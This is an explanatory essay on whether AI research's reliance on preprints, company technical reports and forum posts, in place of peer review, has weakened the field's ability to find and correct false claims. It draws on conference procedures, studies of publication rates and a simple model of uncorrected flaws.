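# Has the move from peer review to preprints and blogs weakened AI research's ability to check its own claims?

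## How AI research is published and checked

In peer review, independent experts assess a paper and advise a conference or journal whether to publish it. Much artificial intelligence research reaches readers before peer review, and some never goes through it. Researchers post preprints (papers made public without waiting for review), usually on the online repository arXiv. Companies describe their own models in technical reports, mostly without outside review, and some research, notably on AI safety, comes out only as blog or forum posts. Other researchers cite and build on all of this work.

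Critics say that this way of publishing has weakened the field's ability to correct itself. A field corrects itself when someone finds a false or unsupported claim and makes the finding known, and other people then stop relying on the claim. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method makes a model better at mathematics, but the gain comes from a bug in the scoring code. The field hasn't corrected itself if a reader spots the bug and tells no one, or if the reader posts a note about it but later papers keep citing the gain. Who can take these steps, and when, depends on how the paper is published.

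### One paper at a large conference

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, while most other scientists publish in journals. Selective conferences typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, according to Sutton and Gong (2017). NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest in AI. Its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) gave 6 May as the deadline for full papers and 24 September, about twenty weeks later, as the date authors would learn the outcome. NeurIPS's handbook for authors and reviewers (2026) describes what happens between those dates.

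Authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, plus references, a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics, and any appendices. They may add code and data. They may not have the same work under review at another conference or journal that publishes proceedings.

Reviewers then bid for the papers they want to review, and the conference takes the bids into account when assigning papers. It does not assign a paper to anyone who has shared an employer or a publication with any of its authors in the past three years. A few reviewers have bid deceptively in the past, and under the handbook, colluders risk having all their papers rejected. Many reviewers have also submitted papers in the same round, which gives the organisers some leverage. Late reviewers cannot see the reviews of their own papers until they finish reviewing, or until shortly before the deadline for replying.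 A more senior researcher, called an area chair, oversees each paper and its reviewers.

Each reviewer writes an assessment and scores the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 to 6 and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3, "fairly confident", includes the statement that "Math/other details were not carefully checked"; only a 5 means that the reviewer checked them carefully. Reviewers need not read the appendices, where authors often put proofs and experimental details. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers of theory papers should scrutinize the core arguments enough to have high confidence in the results, but are not expected to verify every line. Reviewers may run the submitted code at their own risk. Conference review therefore mostly tests whether the evidence, as described in the paper,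 supports the claims. It can catch a missing comparison or a broken argument, but it will usually miss a bug in code that no reviewer opens.

Next, the area chair writes an initial summary of the reviews that tells authors which objections could change the decision. NeurIPS introduced this step as a pilot (*Refining the Review Cycle*, 2026). Authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and may report new results, but they cannot submit a revised paper. The reviewers and area chair discuss the answers with the authors and then among themselves. The area chair and a senior area chair make the decision together. An area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers must justify it as thoroughly as if writing a full review.

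When NeurIPS accepts a paper, it expects the authors to update it in response to the reviews before uploading the final version. It publishes those reviews without the reviewers' names. If a paper is rejected, its reviews are published only if the authors opt in within two weeks. The rejected paper may well be on arXiv already. If a reviewer finds a serious flaw in it and the authors don't opt in, the review stays confidential while the preprint stays online, so the preprint's readers don't learn of the flaw.

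Journals remain a smaller, parallel route with no fixed deadlines. The December programme of NeurIPS (2026) includes 88 papers already accepted by journals, 64 of them by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and the rest by two others.

### Preprints, company reports and forum posts

Papers posted to arXiv get a much lighter check than peer review. Hundreds of volunteer subject experts check whether submissions are in the right category and likely to interest researchers. If a submission looks acceptable, "the moderator does nothing and the submission gets posted", according to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page. Moderators can reject plagiarism, course projects and papers without original substance. They give authors no feedback, and arXiv states that moderation is not peer review. According to Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, preprint servers generally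 do basic screening and post papers within a few days.

AI writing tools have strained even arXiv's screening of submissions. When arXiv tightened its limit on submissions per author in October 2026, Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had doubled in two years. By then, arXiv had also stopped accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reported that moderators had previously accepted such articles at their discretion, and that the change did not affect ordinary research papers.

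Once a preprint is up, nobody has the job of checking it. Anyone interested may do so, such as a rival group that wants to use the method or a student who cannot get the code to run. An author who learns of a mistake can post a corrected version or withdraw the paper, but earlier citations of it stay unchanged.

Companies often post their technical reports on arXiv too, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models and Alibaba did for Qwen2.5. Before release, the people who check such a report are normally the writers' colleagues, and the company decides how much of their criticism outsiders see. After release, outsiders can test whatever the company has made available. They can test a lot if anyone can download the model's weights, but if customers can use the model only through a paid service, outsiders can test how it behaves and must trust the company's account of its training.

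Forum posts get the least checking before publication and sometimes the quickest response afterwards. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where much AI safety research appears, readers vote on posts and dispute them in comments directly underneath. Someone who finds an error can report it where later readers will see it, which is harder to do on arXiv or in most conference proceedings. But no editor makes sure that a competent critic reads the post, and the author can leave objections unanswered.

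Preprints and peer review often overlap. Authors submit a paper to the NeurIPS conference and post it on arXiv in the same week. NeurIPS allows this but tells reviewers not to look for the authors' names. It also treats arXiv papers and published papers the same when judging which earlier work a submission must address. One researcher told Zhou and colleagues that people in language technology used to post papers after acceptance, and that the field's main conference has since dropped its rule against posting in the two months before submission. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, posted the report on its R1 reasoning model as a preprint in January 2025. Other groups were trying to reproduce the results within days, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September.

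A paper on arXiv may or may not have been reviewed, so Sutton and Gong call anything authors post online themselves an e-print and keep "preprint" for papers posted before acceptance. Counting all e-prints as preprints will overstate how much of the literature is unreviewed.

### How the field arrived at this arrangement

Computer scientists took to conferences partly for speed, since one round of review takes months and a journal may take much longer. Much of that time can be lost if a paper is rejected, because its authors have to wait for the next deadline, submit elsewhere and may be rejected again, a cycle that Sutton and Gong call "conference ping-pong". arXiv has had a computer science section since 1998, but few people used it in its first decade, and researchers tended to put papers on their own web pages.

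Around 2009 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed in *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science* to separate distributing papers from evaluating them. Authors would post a paper as soon as they thought it was ready. Self-organised groups, which he called Reviewing Entities, could then review any paper at any time, whether or not its authors wanted a review, and publish the review beside it. Reviews would be citable, readers would rate them, and reviewers would build public reputations. LeCun's main complaint was that the existing system held back good work. His leading example was SIFT, David Lowe's method for matching features between images, which conferences began rejecting in 1997 and which later became, by LeCun's account, the most cited paper in the engineering sciences. He also complained that the system gave people no real way to flag errors in papers after publication.

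The proposal combined free posting with organised public criticism, and LeCun relied on the criticism to make free posting safe. He thought a "deluge of terrible papers" was possible but unlikely, since posting alone would earn an author nothing and readers would ignore the bad papers. Ignoring a paper is a weaker remedy than correcting it, because the next reader gets no warning. Other researchers had more immediate worries. *Future Publication Models @ NIPS*, a blog account of a discussion at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), begins its list of concerns with overloaded reviewers, whose decisions become noisier as a result.

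LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, put part of the plan into practice with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which they created in 2012. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student with one paper accepted and one rejected, described the 2016 round in KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016). Authors posted their papers on arXiv the day they submitted them. Registered users could read the anonymous reviewers' reports online, and anyone willing to sign their name could comment. Lipton thought the reviews were good and valued having nearly 900 of them to learn from. Public comment worked less well, and most papers received none. Researchers were reluctant to criticise colleagues under their own names, and some authors solicited comments on their papers. The comments often supplied missing references or suggested experiments. One participant's account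 of a single year can't establish how open review performs in general, but it suggests that the reviews came because the conference assigned people to write them, since few people volunteered criticism.

Distill, an online machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, published interactive articles and explanations that did not fit the usual format. An editor judged whether a submission suited the journal and brought in outside reviewers, whose reviews became public when the article came out. Readers could then raise further problems through a public issue tracker. If an author left a significant problem unaddressed, Distill reserved the right to display it in the article's margin. Few venues have included the second step of self-correction, telling readers about a flaw, so directly in the article itself.

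Distill's editors stopped publishing in July 2021, giving exhaustion as one reason. Volunteers had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article (Distill, 2021). The editors had also become unsure how well peer review catches errors. They suspected it would work better if it focused on important and controversial papers, because reviewers of their discussion articles had worked far harder when they felt the paper mattered. They expected most articles to be self-published in future. These were the opinions of tired people running a small journal and were not based on measurement. The hours are firmer evidence of how much work careful review can take.

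### What "weakened" could mean

The claim that the field's self-correction has weakened can mean two things. It can mean that AI researchers find and drop false claims less reliably now than they did in, say, 2005, or that they do so less reliably than they would if more of the same work went through review. Either can be true without the other. Shared code and a huge readership might have made correction better than it was in 2005, and more review might improve it further. Correction might also have got worse because papers have multiplied faster than competent reviewers, in which case sending every preprint to those same reviewers could make it worse still. Testing the first claim requires the same measurement at two dates. Testing the second requires an experiment or a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed work that is otherwise alike.

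People debating this question also tend to treat three changes from the same years as one: less of the work that people rely on has been peer reviewed, the field has become faster and much larger, and companies disclose less about some of their most influential systems.

The field's speed and size also harm research, whether or not it is peer reviewed. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio describes a research group facing a conference deadline about every two months, with students rushing to publish their ideas for fear that someone else has the same ones. Papers written in such a hurry may be careless even if they later pass review, and the reviewers are rushed too. If published errors have become more common, preprints are only one possible cause.

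Papers also differ in how much they disclose, whether or not they were peer reviewed. Any competent reader can rerun the work in an unreviewed preprint if it comes with its code and data. Several reviewers may have read a conference paper about a company's closed model without being able to see what the model was trained on. More review would help check the conference paper only if the conference required disclosure for acceptance, because otherwise the reviewers would know no more about the training data than other readers do.

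## Arguments about whether review before publication helps a field correct itself

People who think that publishing before review has weakened AI research's ability to correct itself usually rely on four premises:

1. Researchers cite unreviewed claims as though someone had already checked them.
2. Papers that build on a flawed claim inherit the flaw.
3. Speed and competition reward new results more than checking.
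4. People who find errors gain little by reporting them.

Critics of the move away from peer review conclude that false claims survive longer in AI than they would if reviewers saw every paper first. There is some evidence for all four of their premises, but much of it comes from psychology and other fields that put nearly everything through peer review. Since those fields have the same problem, skipping review can't explain it.

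### Citation chains

Suppose a preprint reports that a new training method greatly improves a model's reasoning. Four more preprints cite the result and refine the method. Another paper cites those four and presents the original result as common knowledge. By then the result seems well established, although nobody outside the original research group has checked it.

AI researchers cite a lot of unreviewed work, but a citation isn't always a sign of trust. Alibaba's unreviewed Qwen2.5 technical report had more than 11,000 citations on Google Scholar by May 2026. A researcher who trains Qwen2.5 further has to cite the report to identify the model, and may not care whether the report's benchmark scores are right. To find out how often people treat unreviewed claims as settled, someone would have to read the citing sentences and count those that depend on the claim being true.

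Peer review doesn't stop a field from trusting findings that have failed to replicate. In 2015 a large project failed to replicate 60% of the findings it tested from top psychology journals. According to von Hippel, in *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, the failed findings lost hardly any credibility over the next seven years.

Rohrer and Tierney (2021), in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, note that errors can last for decades and lead to further errors before anyone catches them. Whether a paper inherits a flaw depends on how it uses the earlier work. If a reported gain comes from a bug in the scoring code, a team that writes its own scoring code will probably find that the gain disappears. A team that runs the original code will reproduce the gain and may report that the method works. A team that only mentions the result in its introduction repeats the claim without testing it.

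Research on training models without outside feedback shows how a mistaken claim of progress can arise and be corrected. Some methods reward a model using its own internal signals, such as its confidence, without checking its answers. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that performance tends to rise early in training and then fall below where it started. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, by He and colleagues (2026), reports the same pattern. Anyone who measured only the early part would have seen an improvement. Both papers were also preprints, so other researchers could read the warning without waiting for a conference to accept it.

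### Competition and the decline of methods

In early 2020, Bengio called for slower publication, blaming the pressure to publish or perish (Synced, 2020). His impression was that machine learning students finish a PhD with at least 50% more papers than students did 20 or 30 years earlier. Some came to him two months before a deadline asking for a project they could finish in time. He also thought that rejected papers would eventually get in if they were resubmitted to one conference after another, because reviewers' judgments are noisy.

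But the deadlines Bengio blamed belong to peer-reviewed conferences, and he credited arXiv with spreading ideas faster than conferences could. Under his proposal, authors would submit to a fast journal whenever they were ready, and conferences would choose papers from those the journal had accepted. Preprints make this practical because other researchers can use an idea while the journal is still reviewing the paper. So Bengio's post supports the premise about speed and competition, but his remedy keeps preprints and changes peer review.

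Reviewers can also add to the pressure for impressive numbers. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers often mistake scale and complexity for depth. Authors then have a reason to run large experiments aimed at a record score, even when a small experiment would better show why a method works.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, used a simulation to show how competition for publications could ruin a field's methods even if every researcher were honest. The simulated field has 100 laboratories. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and labs can publish positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones. Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for its rigour. Careful work takes longer, so the probability that a lab starts a study at any given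 step is

*h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

Effort also reduces false positives. If *W* is a lab's power, meaning its chance of detecting a true effect, then the chance that it finds support for a false hypothesis is

*α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

Labs in the model start with statistical power of 0.8 and effort of 75, which gives them a false-positive rate of 0.05 and about a 63% chance of starting a new study in each time step. Every 1,000 new hypotheses they test produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so a little over a third of published findings are false. If effort falls to 1 while power stays the same, the false-positive rate rises to 0.67, and the same 1,000 tests produce 80 true positives and 600 false ones. Because studies also take less time, the combined effect is that a lab publishes almost nine times as often as before, and 88% of what it publishes is false.

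After each step in the model, one of the older labs closes, and a lab with a high publication score founds a new one that copies its methods with occasional small changes. Less careful labs publish more and so found more new labs, and average effort falls sharply even though no lab decides to be careless.

Smaldino and McElreath then let the labs in their model replicate one another's findings, on terms that strongly favoured careful work. Labs could publish every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had earned by publishing it. Effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly when a quarter or even half of all studies had to be replications. In a simplified version with enough replication, careless labs did worse than careful ones on average, but a few careless labs were never caught, and these had the highest scores. In the full model,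 labs like these started most of the new labs.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, simulated labs publish through peer review, but competition still makes their methods worse. They point out that reviewers find false positives hard to spot, and that stricter journals would leave the reward for quantity in place. They also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in social and behavioural science journals from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24% and didn't improve over the period, despite repeated calls for better-powered studies. The model and these data support the premise that competition can damage methods, but not the claim that preprints are the cause.

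The collapse isn't inevitable either. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) modelled labs that can also put effort into theory, and so test hypotheses that are more likely to be true. They found that this option promotes better science despite the pressure to publish. Quick replication could also protect AI research, but only if people have a reason to check each other's results. A replication in Smaldino and McElreath's model takes as long as a new study, whereas a rival with the code can sometimes rerun an AI experiment in an afternoon.

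### What critics gain

Psychologists have had little reason to replicate published findings. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, cites a search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900, in which only about 1% of papers were replications. Fewer than half of those came from entirely different investigators. Alex Holcombe, quoted in Gelman (2014), thought the problem was getting worse because growing competition for space in prestigious journals had made studies that would confirm or correct earlier findings "a losing proposition". Researchers have little incentive to correct their own work either. LSE (2021) pointed out in a blog post that corrections take time away from new papers, which employers often count.

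Journals can also delay a rebuttal that critics could post on a forum the day they finish it. In March 2022 *Geophysical Research Letters* published a short climate paper, and Gavin Schmidt and two colleagues wrote a rebuttal within a couple of days. According to Schmidt's *With journals, it's all about the wedding, never about the marriage* (2024), they formally submitted it to the journal only in December, partly because the journal had to update its website to accept comments.

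Ioannidis makes an exception for some fields, where refutations are attractive to publish if the original claim has drawn a lot of attention and the refutation is quick and easy. A famous AI result with public code meets both conditions, and DeepSeek's R1 report drew attempts at reproduction within days. Most AI papers never get that much attention.

The argument against publishing first also depends on the premise that reviewers would catch a useful share of the flaws, which is missing from the list. Experiments at AI conferences have directly measured parts of this, and some philosophers doubt the premise on more general grounds.

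### The case for publishing first

Heesen and Bright argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) that science should abolish review before publication. As in LeCun's proposal, authors would post papers when they judged them ready, and reviews would follow. Journals would then select collections from the posted papers. Heesen and Bright consider only whether this would produce more knowledge in less time. They expect findings to spread sooner and researchers to be able to decide for themselves which papers deserve their time. Careers would depend less on the verdicts of an editor and up to three reviewers, and more on how other scientists used the work over the years.

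They also dispute that reviewers control quality. If reviewers could recognise good work, even imperfectly, their verdicts on the same manuscript should tend to agree. Studies mostly find little agreement, and at one leading medical journal it was barely above chance. Prestigious journals also retract more papers and publish more exaggerated effects than lesser ones. Fraud usually gets past reviewers, who read the paper without repeating the work.

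Disagreement among reviewers is weaker evidence that review fails to find errors than that it fails to rank papers by merit. Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 10% chance of noticing a serious bug. At least one will notice it 27% of the time, and in most of those cases the other two will miss it. Review has worked despite the disagreement, provided the editor listens to the reviewer who found the bug. The retractions are also hard to interpret, because more people scrutinise papers in prestigious journals.

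Heesen and Bright conclude that abolishing review would do at least as well as keeping it on every point where the evidence is adequate. They treat the other points as neutral and acknowledge that this leaves considerable uncertainty. They are least confident about two problems. Journalists and policymakers would lose a sign that at least one disinterested expert had approved a paper. Famous researchers might also get even more of the attention, because unknown authors could no longer win readers by publishing in a prestigious journal. In AI, the beneficiaries could include well-known companies, whose reports people read regardless of who has checked them.

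A reply in the same journal, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022), adds that Heesen and Bright leave out the drawbacks of changing systems and some ways in which review before publication may reduce bias. It also points to the drawbacks of having more papers published, which are especially relevant to AI, where readers already have more papers than they can examine.

Heesen and Bright expect curiosity and the hope of credit to keep researchers commenting on one another's work. Most papers at the 2016 ICLR conference received no public comments, which is weak evidence against this. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, a later paper by Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), uses a mathematical result to argue for review by a crowd. In its simplest form, the result is that when people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority is more likely to be right in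 a larger group. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. However, readers who follow a famous researcher's opinion on social media aren't judging independently, so a thousand of them may add little to the first. A majority vote also can't correct an error that most of the crowd lack the expertise to see.

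In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician Donoho gives a different reason to think AI research can check itself. Donoho attributes the speed of progress in machine learning to three practices: researchers share data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on common tasks with public scores. When all three are in place, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it and start modifying it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility".

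Donoho argues that frictionless reproducibility fails if shared data, shared code or a common task is missing. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest, had public data and a common task, but most teams didn't share their code, so other researchers couldn't build on their work. In much clinical research the patient data are private, so outsiders have no common dataset to work on. Where researchers share data and code but have no common task, others can rerun the analysis but have less reason to do so. Donoho also contrasts this approach with the older practice of releasing some code and data and describing the rest in the paper. People who tried to reproduce such work kept running into undocumented steps. If they got a different answer, they couldn't easily tell whether the original result was wrong or they had missed a step.

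This is probably the best argument that AI needs prior review less than psychology does. But rerunning a program that contains a scoring bug gives the same wrong score. To find the bug, someone has to read the code or test the claim another way. Common tasks also focus researchers on the score, and Koch and Peterson, who study the sociology of AI, describe benchmarks as the field's system of evaluation. Donoho warns that a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that happened to score well, and he relies on researchers to examine the methods as well as the ranking. He does not treat this as a replacement for reviewers, and lists open referee reports among the resources that help the community judge work. Some large AI companies also share too little for anyone else to rerun their experiments.

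Other opponents of prior review trust readers to sort good papers from bad. Adam Mastroianni, in Experimental History's *The dance of the naked emperors*, calls peer review a failed experiment and suggests that scientists could upload their papers and let people respond. Science managed without universal review for a long time. Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review* dates the spread of review to the 1950s and notes that *Nature* didn't require it until 1973. But a reader in 1930 had far fewer papers to sort, and review spread as government funding grew and the number of scientists and papers rose sharply.

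Readers of AI research now face growth of that kind within months. Jessica's post on a statistics blog, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, cites reports that submissions to one round of ACL, a leading language technology conference, rose from about 10,000 to more than 17,000. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* used to receive 500 papers about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. Overloaded reviewers judge papers less consistently, which encourages people to submit sloppy papers in the hope of getting lucky, and those papers add to the load. Readers who sort papers for themselves face the same volume with no one to divide up the work.

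### The defence of peer review

Defenders of peer review reply that readers' comments are a poor substitute. Editors look for reviewers who know the subject, whereas people who comment on a forum post may lack expertise and share the writer's assumptions. Anonymous reviewers can criticise a powerful colleague without fear of retaliation. They can also recommend against publication until the writer fixes a problem, which commenters can't do. These points apply most strongly to AI safety research that appears only on forums, since its readers often belong to the same small community as its writers.

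Most researchers support peer review. In a survey by Ware and Monkman (2008), 93% of respondents disagreed that peer review is unnecessary, and most said it had improved their last published paper. Some evidence also suggests that reviewers can recognise promising work. Card and DellaVigna (2020) studied submissions to four top economics journals and found that papers reviewers recommended more strongly later collected more citations. Li and Agha (2015) found a similar pattern among grants from the US National Institutes of Health. These results count against the view that reviewers' verdicts are mostly noise. But citations measure influence, and an exciting false claim can be very influential. None of these studies measured how many serious errors reviewers catch.

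Ioannidis gives reasons to doubt that either reviewers or readers reliably catch false findings. In psychology, he estimates, about 96% of published findings had no replication attempt, and about 53% were false findings that nobody had challenged. He calculated the second figure from assumptions about how many hypotheses are true and how much statistical power the studies have, and other assumptions give figures from 30% to 95%. Nearly all of this literature had passed peer review. Yet Ioannidis also warns that lowering or removing standards for publication could bring "a flurry of junk". He argues that visible progress doesn't prove a field healthy, because correct results can multiply while false ones multiply faster. Better AI systems are therefore weak evidence that most AI papers are right.

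If no publishing system guarantees correction, one can instead look for signs that people in a field are correcting errors. Vazire and Holcombe (2021) consider journal peer review inadequate for self-correction and propose looking for transparency and critical appraisal, both of which outsiders can verify. For AI, this might mean counting how many papers come with usable code and how often researchers publish critiques of one another's work. A field could do well or badly on both measures regardless of how much it reviews before publication.

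### A simple model of uncorrected flaws

Review before publication and criticism after it both reduce the number of flawed claims in circulation. How well one can substitute for the other depends on two rates. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of seriously flawed papers that review before publication stops or repairs. The correction rate, *c*, is the yearly chance that someone publicly corrects a remaining flaw.

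If researchers write *N* papers a year and a share *e* of them have a serious flaw, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) flawed claims enter the literature each year. When the literature contains *S* uncorrected flawed claims, people correct *c* × *S* of them a year. The stock stops changing when these two numbers are equal:

*S* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) / *c*

The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements of AI research. In every row a fifth of papers have a serious flaw (*e* = 0.2).

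| Situation | Papers a year (*N*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Correction rate (*c*) | Uncorrected flawed claims (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 7,000 |
| No review | 10,000 | 0 | 0.20 | 10,000 |
| No review, more correction afterwards | 10,000 | 0 | 0.29 | about 7,000 |
| Review, but half the flawed papers it catches stay on arXiv | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 8,500 |
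| Twice the papers, same number of checkers, review | 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 28,000 |
| Twice the papers, same number of checkers, no review | 20,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 40,000 |

With these numbers, dropping review raises the stock of standing flaws from 7,000 to 10,000. The rise would be gradual, reaching about 9,000 after five years, so a field could miss it at first. To cancel it out, people would have to correct flaws about 43% faster. Researchers who no longer had to review might use the time, which Heesen and Bright discuss, to check the published papers that matter most to them. But if critics still gain little, many would use it to write more papers.

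In this model, an increase in the number of papers does far more damage than the loss of review. When volume doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, each paper gets half the attention, so the correction rate halves. Twice as many flaws enter and each lasts twice as long, so the stock of uncorrected flaws quadruples. Even if review catches 30% of flawed papers, the stock reaches 28,000. Reviewers would have to catch more than 82% of flawed papers to hold the stock at 7,000.

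A rejection doesn't stop a flawed paper if the preprint stays on arXiv and people keep citing it. In the first row of the table, reviewers catch 600 flawed papers a year. If half of those stay online uncorrected, the true detection rate is 0.15 and the stock is 8,500. If all of them do, review doesn't reduce the stock.

Dropping review could also raise *e*, the share of flawed papers, because authors who expect a reviewer to read their work may check it more carefully. If *e* rose to 0.25, the stock without review would be 12,500. But conference review could itself raise *e*, if Bengio is right that deadlines make people submit unfinished work.

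In the model, every flaw also has the same chance of correction, which is unrealistic. Suppose that, without review, a tenth of papers are widely read and have a correction rate of 0.5, while the rest have a rate of 0.1. The widely read papers would then contain 400 uncorrected flawed claims and the rest 18,000. A flaw would last two years on average in a widely read paper and ten in one of the others. Reviewers who caught 30% of flawed papers in both groups would reduce these totals by 120 and 5,400. Review would therefore prevent many more lasting errors in papers that few people read, although an error in a widely read paper can mislead many more researchers while it lasts.

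## Publication records and interviews: how much AI research goes unreviewed, and why

The harm preprints can do depends on how many never pass review and how long the others circulate before reviewers see them. The best counts cover all of computer science and stop in 2017. Newer figures for AI cover submissions and citations, which are less direct evidence.

### Matching preprints to publications

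In *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for published versions of 141,961 computer science papers first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. The arXiv records themselves listed a publication for 28.7% of the papers. The researchers matched another 37.0% to a paper with the same title and first author in Crossref or DBLP, two large publication databases.

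The remaining papers were harder to match because authors often change a title during review. The researchers trained a language model to identify pairs of titles that belonged to the same paper, and accepted a pair it identified only if the preprint's first author was also an author of the published paper. This added 11.4%, for a total of about 77%.

The other 23% is a poor estimate of how much work went unreviewed. The matching model was right on only 78% of its test cases, so it probably missed some published versions and reported others that don't exist. Some papers may have appeared in venues that neither database covers. Others were submitted to a journal or conference but not accepted, so reviewers may well have read them.

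Other features of the count make review look more common than it was. Lin and colleagues included papers that authors put on arXiv only after publication. All of these count as published, so leaving them out would lower the published share. About a tenth of the published papers were book chapters, which may be checked less thoroughly than conference papers.

The share of preprints that reached publication fell over the decade. Lin and colleagues attribute this to preprints growing in number faster than publications, but later preprints also had less time to be published. They collected their data in the second half of 2019, so a preprint from December 2017 had less than two years to pass review, possibly after several rejections.

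Papers that stayed unpublished were rarely cited. Their median citation count was 1, against 10 for published papers, and 37% had no citations. Review may not have caused the difference, since good papers tend to attract both reviewers' approval and readers. There were exceptions, such as ADADELTA, a method for training neural networks that had more than 3,000 citations by 2019 without ever being published. If most unreviewed papers have few readers, the risk of a widely repeated error comes mainly from the few that are heavily cited.

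People who read a paper on arXiv may not benefit from its peer review. Many of the papers published under new titles still had old versions on arXiv that didn't link to the published ones. A professor whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed complained that Google Scholar favours arXiv versions and makes the published ones harder to find. If reviewers had made the authors withdraw a claim, someone who found the arXiv version through a search could still read and cite that claim.

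### When conference authors post their papers

Sutton and Gong worked in the opposite direction, searching arXiv for every paper published at 63 leading computer science conferences from 2007 to 2017. They found about 1% of the 2007 papers and 23% of the 2017 papers. Of the 2017 papers on arXiv, 56% had appeared there before the conference announced its decision, so roughly 13% of all the 2017 papers were preprints in the strict sense.

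The conferences differed widely. The table gives Sutton and Gong's figures for four of them in 2017.

| Conference | Accepted papers | On arXiv at any time | On arXiv before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | 427 | 65% | 48% |
| ACL (language technology) | 290 | 46% | 9% |
| AAAI (artificial intelligence) | 661 | 25% | 12% |
| SIGIR (information retrieval) | 77 | 21% | 0% |

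Conference rules probably account for some of the variation. ICML let authors post preprints whenever they liked. AAAI and SIGIR asked them not to post during review, although many AAAI authors seem not to have known this. ACL required authors to declare any arXiv preprint and rejected papers without review if they hadn't. ACL authors used arXiv heavily, but most waited until after acceptance.

These figures are probably a little low. Sutton and Gong counted a match only when the titles were identical, which they estimated would miss about 6% of the papers on arXiv, and they didn't search other repositories or authors' own websites. They couldn't study rejected papers, because most conferences keep those confidential. Every paper they counted had passed review, so the rise from 1% to 23% is a change in when and where people could read reviewed work, and isn't evidence that authors were avoiding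 review.

### Growth inside and outside review

Since then arXiv has grown rapidly, and AI accounts for much of the growth. Contaldi (2026) found that the number of computer science papers on arXiv grew by 24% a year between January 2022 and November 2025. The number in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew by 47% a year, more than quadrupling over the period, while the number outside computer science grew by 8% a year. Contaldi, a physicist, had an AI agent carry out the analysis and write the first draft. In September 2026 the AI category received 6,008 papers.

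Some of that growth may come from relabelling. A paper can appear in several categories, and authors may now add the AI label to work they would once have listed only under machine learning, a category that grew by 18% a year. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent limits on authors, writes that submissions to the AI category rose more than sixfold in the two years to September 2026, but Contaldi's growth rates imply that they roughly doubled.

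Researchers have mostly posted preprints in addition to submitting their work for review. If they were abandoning review, submissions to conferences and journals should have fallen or at least stopped growing, but they have grown quickly. Submissions to ICLR rose from 67 in 2013 to 647 in 2017, by Sutton and Gong's count. The more recent figures in Jessica's blog post amount to a rise of about 70% in submissions for one round of ACL and a tripling of the submission rate at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

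Submission counts exaggerate the amount of reviewed work, because researchers often resubmit rejected papers at the next deadline, and those papers are counted again. The number of reviewed papers can also rise while their share of all AI research falls, as happened up to 2017 among the preprints Lin and colleagues studied. The submission figures rule out a widespread move away from peer review, but they don't show whether review has kept up with the growth in research.

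### Who relies on preprints

People outside AI research also use its papers before peer review is complete. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research that organisations cited in public comments to regulators. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. Civil society groups had the highest share, at 51%, and trade groups the lowest, at 26%, but the type of organisation no longer mattered after the analysis controlled for comment length and repeat commenters.

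The comments cited 921 different preprints, and 43.5% of these later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, far below the 77% in the older computer science data. Many of the cited preprints were recent and some will still be published, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that AI authors now skip review more often. But for now, regulators reading the comments have only the unreviewed versions of those preprints to go on.

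AI policy papers have also become more likely to cite preprints. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, collected papers from 2015 to 2024 that matched the search terms "AI" and "policy": 6,252 from the United States, 6,165 from Europe and 1,045 from South Korea. The yearly share that cited arXiv rose in all three places, jumping sharply in the United States around the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, and climbing more steadily in South Korea.

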